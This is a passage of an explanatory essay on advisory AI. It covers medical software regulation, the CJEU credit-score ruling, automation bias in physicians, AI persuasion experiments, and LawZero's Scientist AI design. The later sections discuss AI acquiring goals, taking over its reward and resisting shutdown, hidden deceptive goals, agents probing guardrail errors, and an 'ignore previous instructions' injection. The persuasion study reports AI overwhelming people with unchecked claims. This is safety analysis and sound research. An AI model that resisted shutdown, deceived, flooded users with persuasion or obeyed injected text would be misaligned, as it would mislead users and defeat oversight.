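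The 2022 version treated urgency as a reason to doubt that software was only making recommendations. FDA now considers urgency only under the review criterion, when judging whether the doctor has time to examine the reasons. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore avoid enforcement, while software that predicts one within 24 hours generally can't. Deoras added that some 24-hour predictions may still leave enough time.

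The revision is also more lenient toward software that gives one answer instead of a list. Such software still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic. A doctor who sees a single drug has to think of alternatives unaided, so the reasons shown beside it matter more.

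Under the new text, developers should put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. This is sensible, because a program could technically provide the basis for its advice by attaching 40 studies that no doctor will open. But the criterion depends on whether the software is intended to let doctors review that basis, not on whether they do. The FDA may ask for evidence from usability tests, but has no specific recommendations about which tests would be enough.

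### A credit score that decides a loan

The European case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. After the data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

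The question concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

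CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out the Wiesbaden court's worry that an applicant could be refused a loan because of a score and have no way to get it explained. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. If so, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The lender would have to, but couldn't, because SCHUFA had never shared that logic.

On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the effect on the applicant was significant because, in the facts before the court, a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The ruling brings credit scores under Article 22 but doesn't ban them. According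 to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court treats Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

Suppose a loan officer clicks "Get score", and a program makes one model call, displays a number and stops. The program has all four properties, and a human sends the refusal. If the officer nearly always follows the number, the score would still count as the decision under the judgment. This is the case's main lesson for non-agentic tools, although the judgment concerned credit agencies and may not cover every kind of advice.

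The court gave no threshold for "draws strongly", and agreement rates alone can't supply one. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. The officers may be following the score, or they may see the same unpaid debts that lowered it. The bank could find out by hiding the score from officers for a sample of past applications. If they would have refused 95 without it, the score changed little, but if they would have refused only 60, it determined many of the outcomes.

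Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the duty to comply falls on the credit agency when lenders rely heavily on its scores. Yet the agency may not know how a lender's staff use them. The same score could be a decision at one bank and only a piece of evidence at another. An agency that wants to avoid Article 22 would have to find out how its customers use its scores, which seems a reasonable burden given how much depends on them.

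A later case concerned what explanation a person can demand. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025, the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

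The FDA's review criterion gives doctors the reasons for a recommendation before they decide, while the GDPR gives applicants the reasons for a decision, usually after a refusal. A good explanation can exempt medical software even if every doctor follows the software's advice blindly, but it can't stop a credit score from counting as a decision under the GDPR. How much a tool's design and use each matter depends on how people respond to advice.

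### Physicians with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of over-reliance on AI, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

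| Average result over six cases | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. They were probably larger in the altered cases, because these averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the reasoning score fell by about 23 points in the cases with wrong advice.

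NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70 per cent in each group did. That free choice is what human invocation requires, but the errors still affected their judgement.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did measure accuracy without AI advice, and incorrect recommendations brought accuracy significantly below that baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The same review reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check.

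Experience helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
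|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and half the cases in the Pakistani trial contained errors. A good product would be wrong much less often, so the experiments are a limited guide to total harm in a hospital, but they show what can happen when an error occurs. Rare errors might be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen 200 good recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely.

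### Advice that improved decisions

Other experiments found that doctors benefit from advice overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then looked at an AI answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

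Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is right when the physician is wrong, and how often it is wrong when the physician is right. In the study, the AI was right and the physician's first answer was wrong in 171 decisions, and physicians accepted the correction in 64 per cent of them. The physician was right and the AI wrong in 48 decisions, and physicians accepted the AI's answer in 35 per cent of those. At these acceptance rates, the harm would cancel the benefit only if the second kind of case were about 1.8 times as common as the first. In the study, the first kind was 3.6 times as common as the second. A much weaker model could do more harm than good, though physicians would probably also learn to trust it less.

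The sources given with each answer had a mixed effect. Physicians accepted the correction 77 per cent of the time when they thought at least one source supported a correct answer, compared with 34 per cent when they thought none did. But they kept only 8 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 23 of 25 when no source did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random. Still, the result is awkward for the FDA's approach, because a citation can make wrong advice more convincing.

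Removing all the citations would be a mistake. The AI was right on 93 per cent of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, and on only 66 per cent of the others. Physicians were sensible to give weight to a supporting source, but went wrong when the source only appeared to support the answer. A developer could use a separate check to find and remove citations that don't support the answer before physicians see them.

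*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, who gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations didn't prevent it. The paper also describes two trials with better results. In 2025, Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

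In an earlier trial with 50 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to a model brought no significant improvement. Doctors with AI did improve in the 2025 and 2026 trials, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either. If that becomes the normal result, a hospital could no longer justify human review just by saying it improves accuracy on written cases. It would need other reasons, such as a doctor's knowledge of things missing from the record, or a patient's wish for a person to be responsible.

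Some trials report very little harm from wrong advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's output in 32 observations (0.6 per cent) and adopted an error from the AI in 12 (0.2 per cent). These percentages are of all observations, including the many in which the model was right, so they depend on the model's reliability as well as the pathologists' vigilance. The low rates are good for patients, but they don't show how often the pathologists would notice a mistake.

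A warning can help people notice a model's errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from three other models' judgements. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A scaffold could add the three models' ratings to every request without a loop.

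### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI that was told to win an argument, an instruction nobody gave the model in these medical trials. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

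| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

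Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

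The participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied. A typical conversation contained 37 claims in 14 minutes, an average of one every 23 seconds, and few people could check facts at that rate while also reading and replying.

A chatbot could do all this while having all four properties, since it would make one model call per message and change no files. The instruction to persuade would be in the scaffold, where an inspector could read it but the user couldn't. Ordinary advice may well be less persuasive than the replies of a model told to persuade. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. But a few minutes of misplaced confidence may be enough for someone to refuse a loan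 or decide on a course of treatment.

### Reasons, time and a way to refuse

A rule that requires a person to invoke a model controls when the model runs. A click doesn't prove that the person understood what they asked for, much less that they will judge the answer well, so a rule meant to protect judgement has to cover what happens after the output appears.

A legal test of whether a human decides should require reasons that the user can check. For a medical recommendation, these include the patient information used, anything missing from it, and the passages that support the advice. A long explanation is not enough, because length itself is persuasive, so the few facts that would change the decision should come first. To test the reasons, developers can plant errors and compare how many of them doctors catch with and without the explanation. Asking doctors whether they found the explanation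 helpful would instead reward persuasive explanations.

The user also needs time to consider the advice. A log that records when the advice appeared and when the person accepted it can help check this. At 250 words a minute, reading a 500-word recommendation takes two minutes, so someone who accepts it after five seconds can't have read it all. A longer delay doesn't prove that the person read it, since they may have been doing something else. Asking users for their own answer first, as Chanda and colleagues did, at least makes them think about the case before they see the advice, though the study didn't test whether this order reduces over-reliance.

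Finally, refusing the advice must be a realistic choice. Suppose a loan officer handles 30 applications a day and can accept a score with one click but has to write a 15-minute report to override it. Overriding ten scores would take two and a half hours. The officer is formally free to disagree, but the bank has made it much easier to accept the score. In a fairer design, the bank would ask for a short reason either way and give the officer other evidence, such as payslips, and the authority to act on it.

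These requirements would make some tools slower, and in an emergency people could die because of the delay. FDA's treatment of software that warns of sepsis or stroke offers a solution. The agency allows the software even though doctors lack time to review its reasons, but regulates it as a device, so the maker must show that it is safe and effective. The same approach suits software for patients, who often can't assess medical evidence. The exemption doesn't cover that software.

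Testing the software this way works best when the same kind of case comes up often enough to measure errors. It is much less reassuring for a single, unfamiliar proposal that no expert can check, such as the protein design in Yudkowsky's objection to Tool AI. More time and a refusal button would help the user little there, and they would have to depend on how the model selects its answers.

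## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

When nobody can check an answer, its safety depends on why the model produced that answer and not another. Scientist AI is a detailed proposal for controlling those reasons. The model would estimate what is true but have no preference about what happens, which would make the model itself non-agentic, whatever the product around it does. The proposal's lead author is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. In June 2025, he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

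### How a model acquires goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They think today's training methods can produce unintended agency, through imitation and through reward.

A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote, and people write to persuade, bargain or protect themselves. A model that continues such text well will also reproduce behaviour that serves those aims. Developers then usually train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which favours answers that raters like, whether or not they are true. In the extreme case, a capable agent could earn the most reward by taking control of the reward mechanism and preventing anyone from switching the agent off.

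*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), breaks agency down further into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and argues that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk. Karnofsky's Tool AI lacked affordances, since it displayed plans without carrying them out. LawZero wants Scientist AI to have as much intelligence as possible, but few affordances and no goals.

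Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier that only learns the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it gains one if its developer gives one class double weight.

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and a question-answering system uses those theories to give probabilities. If two theories fit all the evidence equally well, and one gives a drug an 80 per cent chance of working while the other gives it 20 per cent, the system answers 50 per cent. An agent rewarded for being certain would have a reason to run an experiment. Scientist AI would report the 50 per cent and stop, though a person could ask it which experiment would best distinguish between the theories.

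Bengio and colleagues proposed using Scientist AI to help scientists, block dangerous actions by AI agents, and help people design more intelligent AI safely. They also argued that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the model closer to that solution. This argument depends on the best solution being safe, which the next paper treats as a separate assumption.

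### Recording who said what

The 2025 paper contains no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, supply the mathematics for the component that answers questions, which they call the Predictor. Their design starts with the training data. Software rewrites each source so that the record is true even if the source was wrong:

| Source | Record in the dataset |
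|---|---|
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" |
| A web page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward | The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated this in 2025 |
| A measurement, a program's output or a proved theorem | The statement itself, as a fact |

Most text becomes a record of the form "someone claimed x", with its author, place and date. The Predictor also has to estimate whether x is true, since that is one possible explanation of why someone claimed it. This trains it to estimate facts that no record states directly. After training, a user can ask for the probability that x is true, rather than what a person would probably say about x.

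Suppose a drug has a 30 per cent chance of working before anyone reports on it. The manufacturer's brochure would praise it with probability 0.95 if it worked and 0.9 if it didn't, so the praise raises the chance only to 31 per cent. An independent trial would report success with probability 0.8 if the drug worked and 0.05 if it didn't, so a successful trial alone would raise the chance from 30 to 87 per cent. A thousand copies of the brochure would add almost nothing to the estimate, but they would give a model trained to continue text a thousand more examples of praise.

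This calculation is Bayes' rule, and the Predictor's training aims at the answers the rule would give for every question. Write P₀ for the prior, the probabilities before any evidence, and Dₙ for a dataset of n records. The target is the Bayesian posterior:

```
Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)
```

Pₙ is the probability of statement y, given the context x and all the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for ordinary language, so a neural network called Q approximates it. Training uses a loss J, a measure of error that is zero only when Q equals Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if its only target is Pₙ, so an honest answer can be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

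For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over several sets of these statements. The Explainer can be creative because the Predictor evaluates everything it generates. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a court that checks the government.

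### Training without feedback from the world

A perfectly honest target isn't enough, because training might pick up goals on the way there. The main safeguard is consequence-invariance. Training must never reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause, or did cause, after release. The Predictor can still learn *about* consequences:

| Allowed | Forbidden |
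|---|---|
| Learning to predict whether an action would cause harm | Rewarding the Predictor because its answer prevented harm |
| Recording later events as ordinary data for a future training run | Feeding the effects of its answers back into the current run |
| Choosing between versions by their results on the fixed dataset | Choosing the version whose published forecasts did best |

The rule covers the training algorithm but not the company that runs it. Even if every training run follows the rule, a company could keep only the models its customers like, as Gwern guessed Google does with versions of Maps. Over many product generations, this could reintroduce some of the pressure the rule removes.

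Bengio and colleagues also define this property formally. They consider a shuffle σ that rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such shuffle, so swapping two futures that are alike under the prior doesn't change its answers. A half-trained Predictor will make uneven errors and fail this test. They therefore apply the requirement to training, which must treat a Predictor and its shuffled version the same way.

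In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent makes itself true. A Predictor could drive the marker to +5 by forecasting "right" whenever it is below 5 and "left" whenever it is above. But each future has an equally likely mirror image, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pulls the marker towards +5 on one side must pull it just as hard towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't bring the marker to +5 from every position, though it could still hold it at 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry rules out only some goals, and the paper leaves open exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain ban on feedback.

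### A forecast that can start a bank run

The ban on feedback matters most when a forecast affects the event it predicts. Suppose a regulator publishes the probability of a run on a shaky bank. A forecast below 0.3 calms depositors, and the chance of a run falls to 0.05. A forecast of 0.3 or more starts a panic, and the chance rises to 0.9. If the regulator publishes nothing, the chance is 0.35.

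Only two forecasts come true: 0.05 and 0.9. In the paper's notation, where "do" marks an action and not merely an observation, they are the values of q that satisfy

```
q = Q(run | do(publish q))
```

Suppose developers train the Predictor on what happens after publication. They use log loss, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the regulator publishes 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits.

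| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.35 | 0.9 | 1.43 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |

Both 0.05 and 0.9 are accurate, but 0.05 has the lower loss, so this training rewards the Predictor for steering depositors away from a run, which is the better outcome here. If the two self-fulfilling forecasts were 0.2 and 0.95, the losses would be 0.72 and 0.29 bits. Training would then favour the forecast that causes the run, because log loss favours the more predictable outcome regardless of how bad it is.

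Training on a fixed dataset gives no such reward, because this week's events aren't in the data. The Predictor learns from past bank runs and forecasts to estimate separately how likely a run is if the regulator publishes 0.05 and how likely it is if the regulator publishes 0.9. The correct answers are 0.05 and 0.9. A Predictor that gives both answers has no error, and it gains nothing from the regulator publishing one forecast rather than the other. The ban on feedback is the main safeguard in this case, and the formal symmetry adds little because a bank run and a quiet week are not interchangeable futures.

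Something still has to choose which number to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues cite one earlier approach, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle. The oracle writes an answer that a device occasionally erases before anyone reads it, and training scores only the erased answers. Influencing readers can't improve the score, because nobody read the answers that were scored. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal similarly suggests asking what would happen in a world where the AI doesn't exist.

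In the example, such an oracle would answer 0.35, the chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. The answer is honest, but if the regulator publishes it, depositors panic and the chance rises to 0.9. Publishing a counterfactual forecast can therefore be dangerous even though training on it is safe.

In the newer design, the predictor is instead asked about each possible forecast in turn, and the scaffold chooses which one to publish. LawZero's researchers have suggested different rules for this choice. Fornasiere and colleagues say the scaffold can ignore consequences, for example by choosing the prediction that commits least about the future. If that means the less certain forecast, the scaffold publishes 0.9 and causes the run. Bengio and colleagues, in the July paper, require explicit criteria that people can audit, and allow the scaffold to prefer the forecast with less predicted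 harm, which here is 0.05.

The second rule is clearly better for depositors, but choosing it reflects a preference about the world. The design moves that preference out of the network's weights and into code that an inspector can read. This is an improvement, but somebody still has to decide which preference to write into the code, and a speculator betting against the bank might choose differently from a regulator.

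### The harm threshold

The scaffold can also withhold an answer. Designers first name a harmful event H, here the bank run. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate how much doing so would increase the log-odds of H compared with silence. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold outputs "no prediction".

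If the system publishes nothing, the log-odds of a run are −0.62. Publishing 0.9 raises them to 2.20, an increase of 2.82, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Publishing 0.05 lowers them, which counts as no increase. The check treats publishing nothing as the safe choice, which would be wrong for a system advising ambulance crews. The paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

Small increases can also add up. If 20 releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4, every one passes, but together they could raise the log-odds by 8, multiplying the odds by about 3,000. The paper therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the period of use. It doesn't prove that a limit on each answer keeps the total below A_safe, and leaves developers to establish this for each product.

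### The safety theorem

Training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce many different Predictors. The theorem limits the probability of getting a dangerous one, meaning a Predictor that would push the total increase above A_safe even behind its own guardrail. It does so in three steps:

1. Sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the honest posterior.
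2. Among randomly initialised Predictors, find the share in each band that is dangerous. Call the largest of these shares R_shell.
3. Let C_bad be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band.

Then, at every training step t,

```
probability that the Predictor at step t is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell
```

If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, that limit would rise to 1, which would not rule out any probability.

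The proof takes a few lines, because the inequality holds within each band and therefore also for the average over bands. The difficulty is in the assumptions:

- Limited enrichment: a finite C_bad exists. Training also never reaches a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. The inequality itself needs only these two conditions.
- Rarity: R_shell is very small. Without this, the inequality is true but useless.
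- Consequence-invariance: training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. This is the main reason to expect a small C_bad.
- Neutral inputs: nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset so that even an honest Predictor would cause harm.
- An adequate guardrail: the exact posterior, used with the guardrail, would stay within A_safe. This makes the end point of training safe.

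Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell in practice. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows which two quantities a critic should challenge.

The paper doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It measures harm by the posterior rather than by the real world, so it can't protect people from a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also excludes adversarial questions, groups of interacting Predictors, agents built on top of a Predictor, and misuse. In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a catastrophe caused by people using AI to concentrate power now seems even more likely than one caused by loss of control.

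Fornasiere and colleagues suggest reducing misuse by limiting what the public can ask. Users could ask only for facts, not about how agents behave. Otherwise, someone could ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Taken literally, this rule would also block the question about the bank run, because the answer depends on what depositors do.

### Could a goal arise by accident?

A network might develop a goal that nobody rewarded. The paper argues that a harmful goal is very unlikely to arise by chance because it would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 people for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

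Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network, however, because one flaw can cause thousands of errors. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 treats a certain style of flattery as harmless. If the chatbot uses that style throughout, that Predictor makes all 10,000 errors, so the probability of making them all is 10⁻⁴. Bengio and colleagues stress that their figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also warn in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. They therefore require training to include enough questions about safety that such a flaw would raise the loss.

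Experiments could partly answer how rare dangerous Predictors are. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it. Sampling random networks would also help little, because people would use trained networks, and an untrained network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one.

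A network could also have a belief or goal that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge." The Explainer is a partial remedy. It must state its reasons as sentences, the Predictor must give each sentence a probability, and inconsistent probabilities raise the loss. A hidden goal would then have to leave traces in the explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors. This would make deception harder, but according to the paper, a network may still contain representations that it can't put into words.

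### Is a predictor without tools useful enough?

Gwern argued that agents outperform tools because agents choose what to learn from. A predictor with a fixed dataset can't pick the next drug dose to test, and may lack the document needed to answer a question.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search, query databases and run programs on the Predictor's behalf, under certain conditions. A tool should make the answer to the current question more accurate, its results should reach the Predictor only as context, and the Predictor must not learn to steer the world through its tool calls. New documents must first go through the same rewriting as the training data, so that a web page containing "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. This should make such attacks harder, though it can't stop one that gets past the rewriting software.

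The reply is convincing for the model, but it weakens the restriction on the product. If one search result determines the next search, the scaffold contains an autonomous loop, no matter how neutral the Predictor is. A scaffold that always ran the same three searches would avoid this but would miss some documents.

Bengio also argues that training on truth might make Scientist AI more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that the companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because the mathematics was still unpublished, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to existing methods. The first explanation is weaker now that the paper is out. The second could still be true, since a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to an idea that then failed might fall behind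 its rivals.

### How the scaffold can bring agency back

A short program can turn an honest predictor into an agent:

```
for each possible action:
    ask Q how likely the action is to achieve
    the user's goal without causing harm
carry out the action with the best answer
```

This is close to the sketch Yudkowsky criticised in 2012, except that the last line here carries out the action instead of reporting it. Bengio described the same idea to Wiblin as the next stage of the research, and said similar mathematics could give the agent similar guarantees. The July paper states that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't, and leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

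The guarantee may not carry over easily, because an agent that searches for good actions also searches for the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, a single harmful proposal would almost certainly be rejected. But if an agent tried 10,000 different harmful proposals and the errors were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one passed. Describing the harm raises a similar problem. According to the paper, a definition of H that could withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

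LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the harm from each proposed action and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. This could make existing agents safer, but it isn't non-agentic assistance in the system-level sense. The checks run without a person asking for them, which breaches human invocation, and the Predictor's output determines whether the agent takes its next step, which breaches the loop condition. A log would record both breaches even if the model had no goals.

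### The data pipeline nobody has built

All of this depends on software that can separate facts from claims across an enormous collection of text. The July paper lists what the software must achieve but gives no algorithm. By default, the software should treat a source as a claim. This is sensible because mistaking a fact for a claim loses some information, while the opposite mistake can teach the Predictor a falsehood.

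The boundary between verified facts and claims is still hard to draw. Bengio and colleagues give the Earth orbiting the Sun as an example of a verified fact, but they also write that scientific theories people have communicated should count as claims. A blood pressure reading in a hospital record is both a measurement and something a nurse typed. The researchers expect occasional errors and suggest checking data quality and withholding answers when the evidence is weak.

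A subtler risk is that the Predictor learns how factual statements are phrased without learning what they mean. Most writing on politics or relationships would enter the dataset as claims rather than facts. When someone asks for the truth on these subjects, the Predictor might give the probability that people would agree with a statement rather than the probability that it is true. The paper's reply is that the truth of a claim usually explains many records at once, so a model that estimates it will compress the data better. This is plausible for whether a drug works, but weaker for a myth that nearly everyone repeats and nobody has tested, since belief in the myth explains the records just as well.

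Researchers can test this before building the whole system. They could ask a trained model for the probability that a statement is true and the probability that a typical writer would assert it, then compare the answers on subjects where popular opinion is known to be wrong. The paper proposes similar paired tests, and checks that answers stay the same after translation or paraphrase, but reports no results.

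### Money, deadlines and critics

LawZero started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed C$300 million for a Berlin office, more researchers and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to Riehl (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount.

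The money should be enough for serious experiments but not for a model that matches the largest commercial ones. Training such a model from scratch would cost billions, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be much cheaper, and the July paper says such experiments could provide evidence about the approach. But they can't fully test the safety argument, because the paper specifies that the real Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

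LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic magazine article from November 2026. Wiblin's introduction to the interview mentions unnamed critics who expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. The worry about timing is reasonable, because a guardrail has to understand the actions it judges, and agents' time horizons will be eight times as long in a year if they keep doubling every four months. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if this one may fail.
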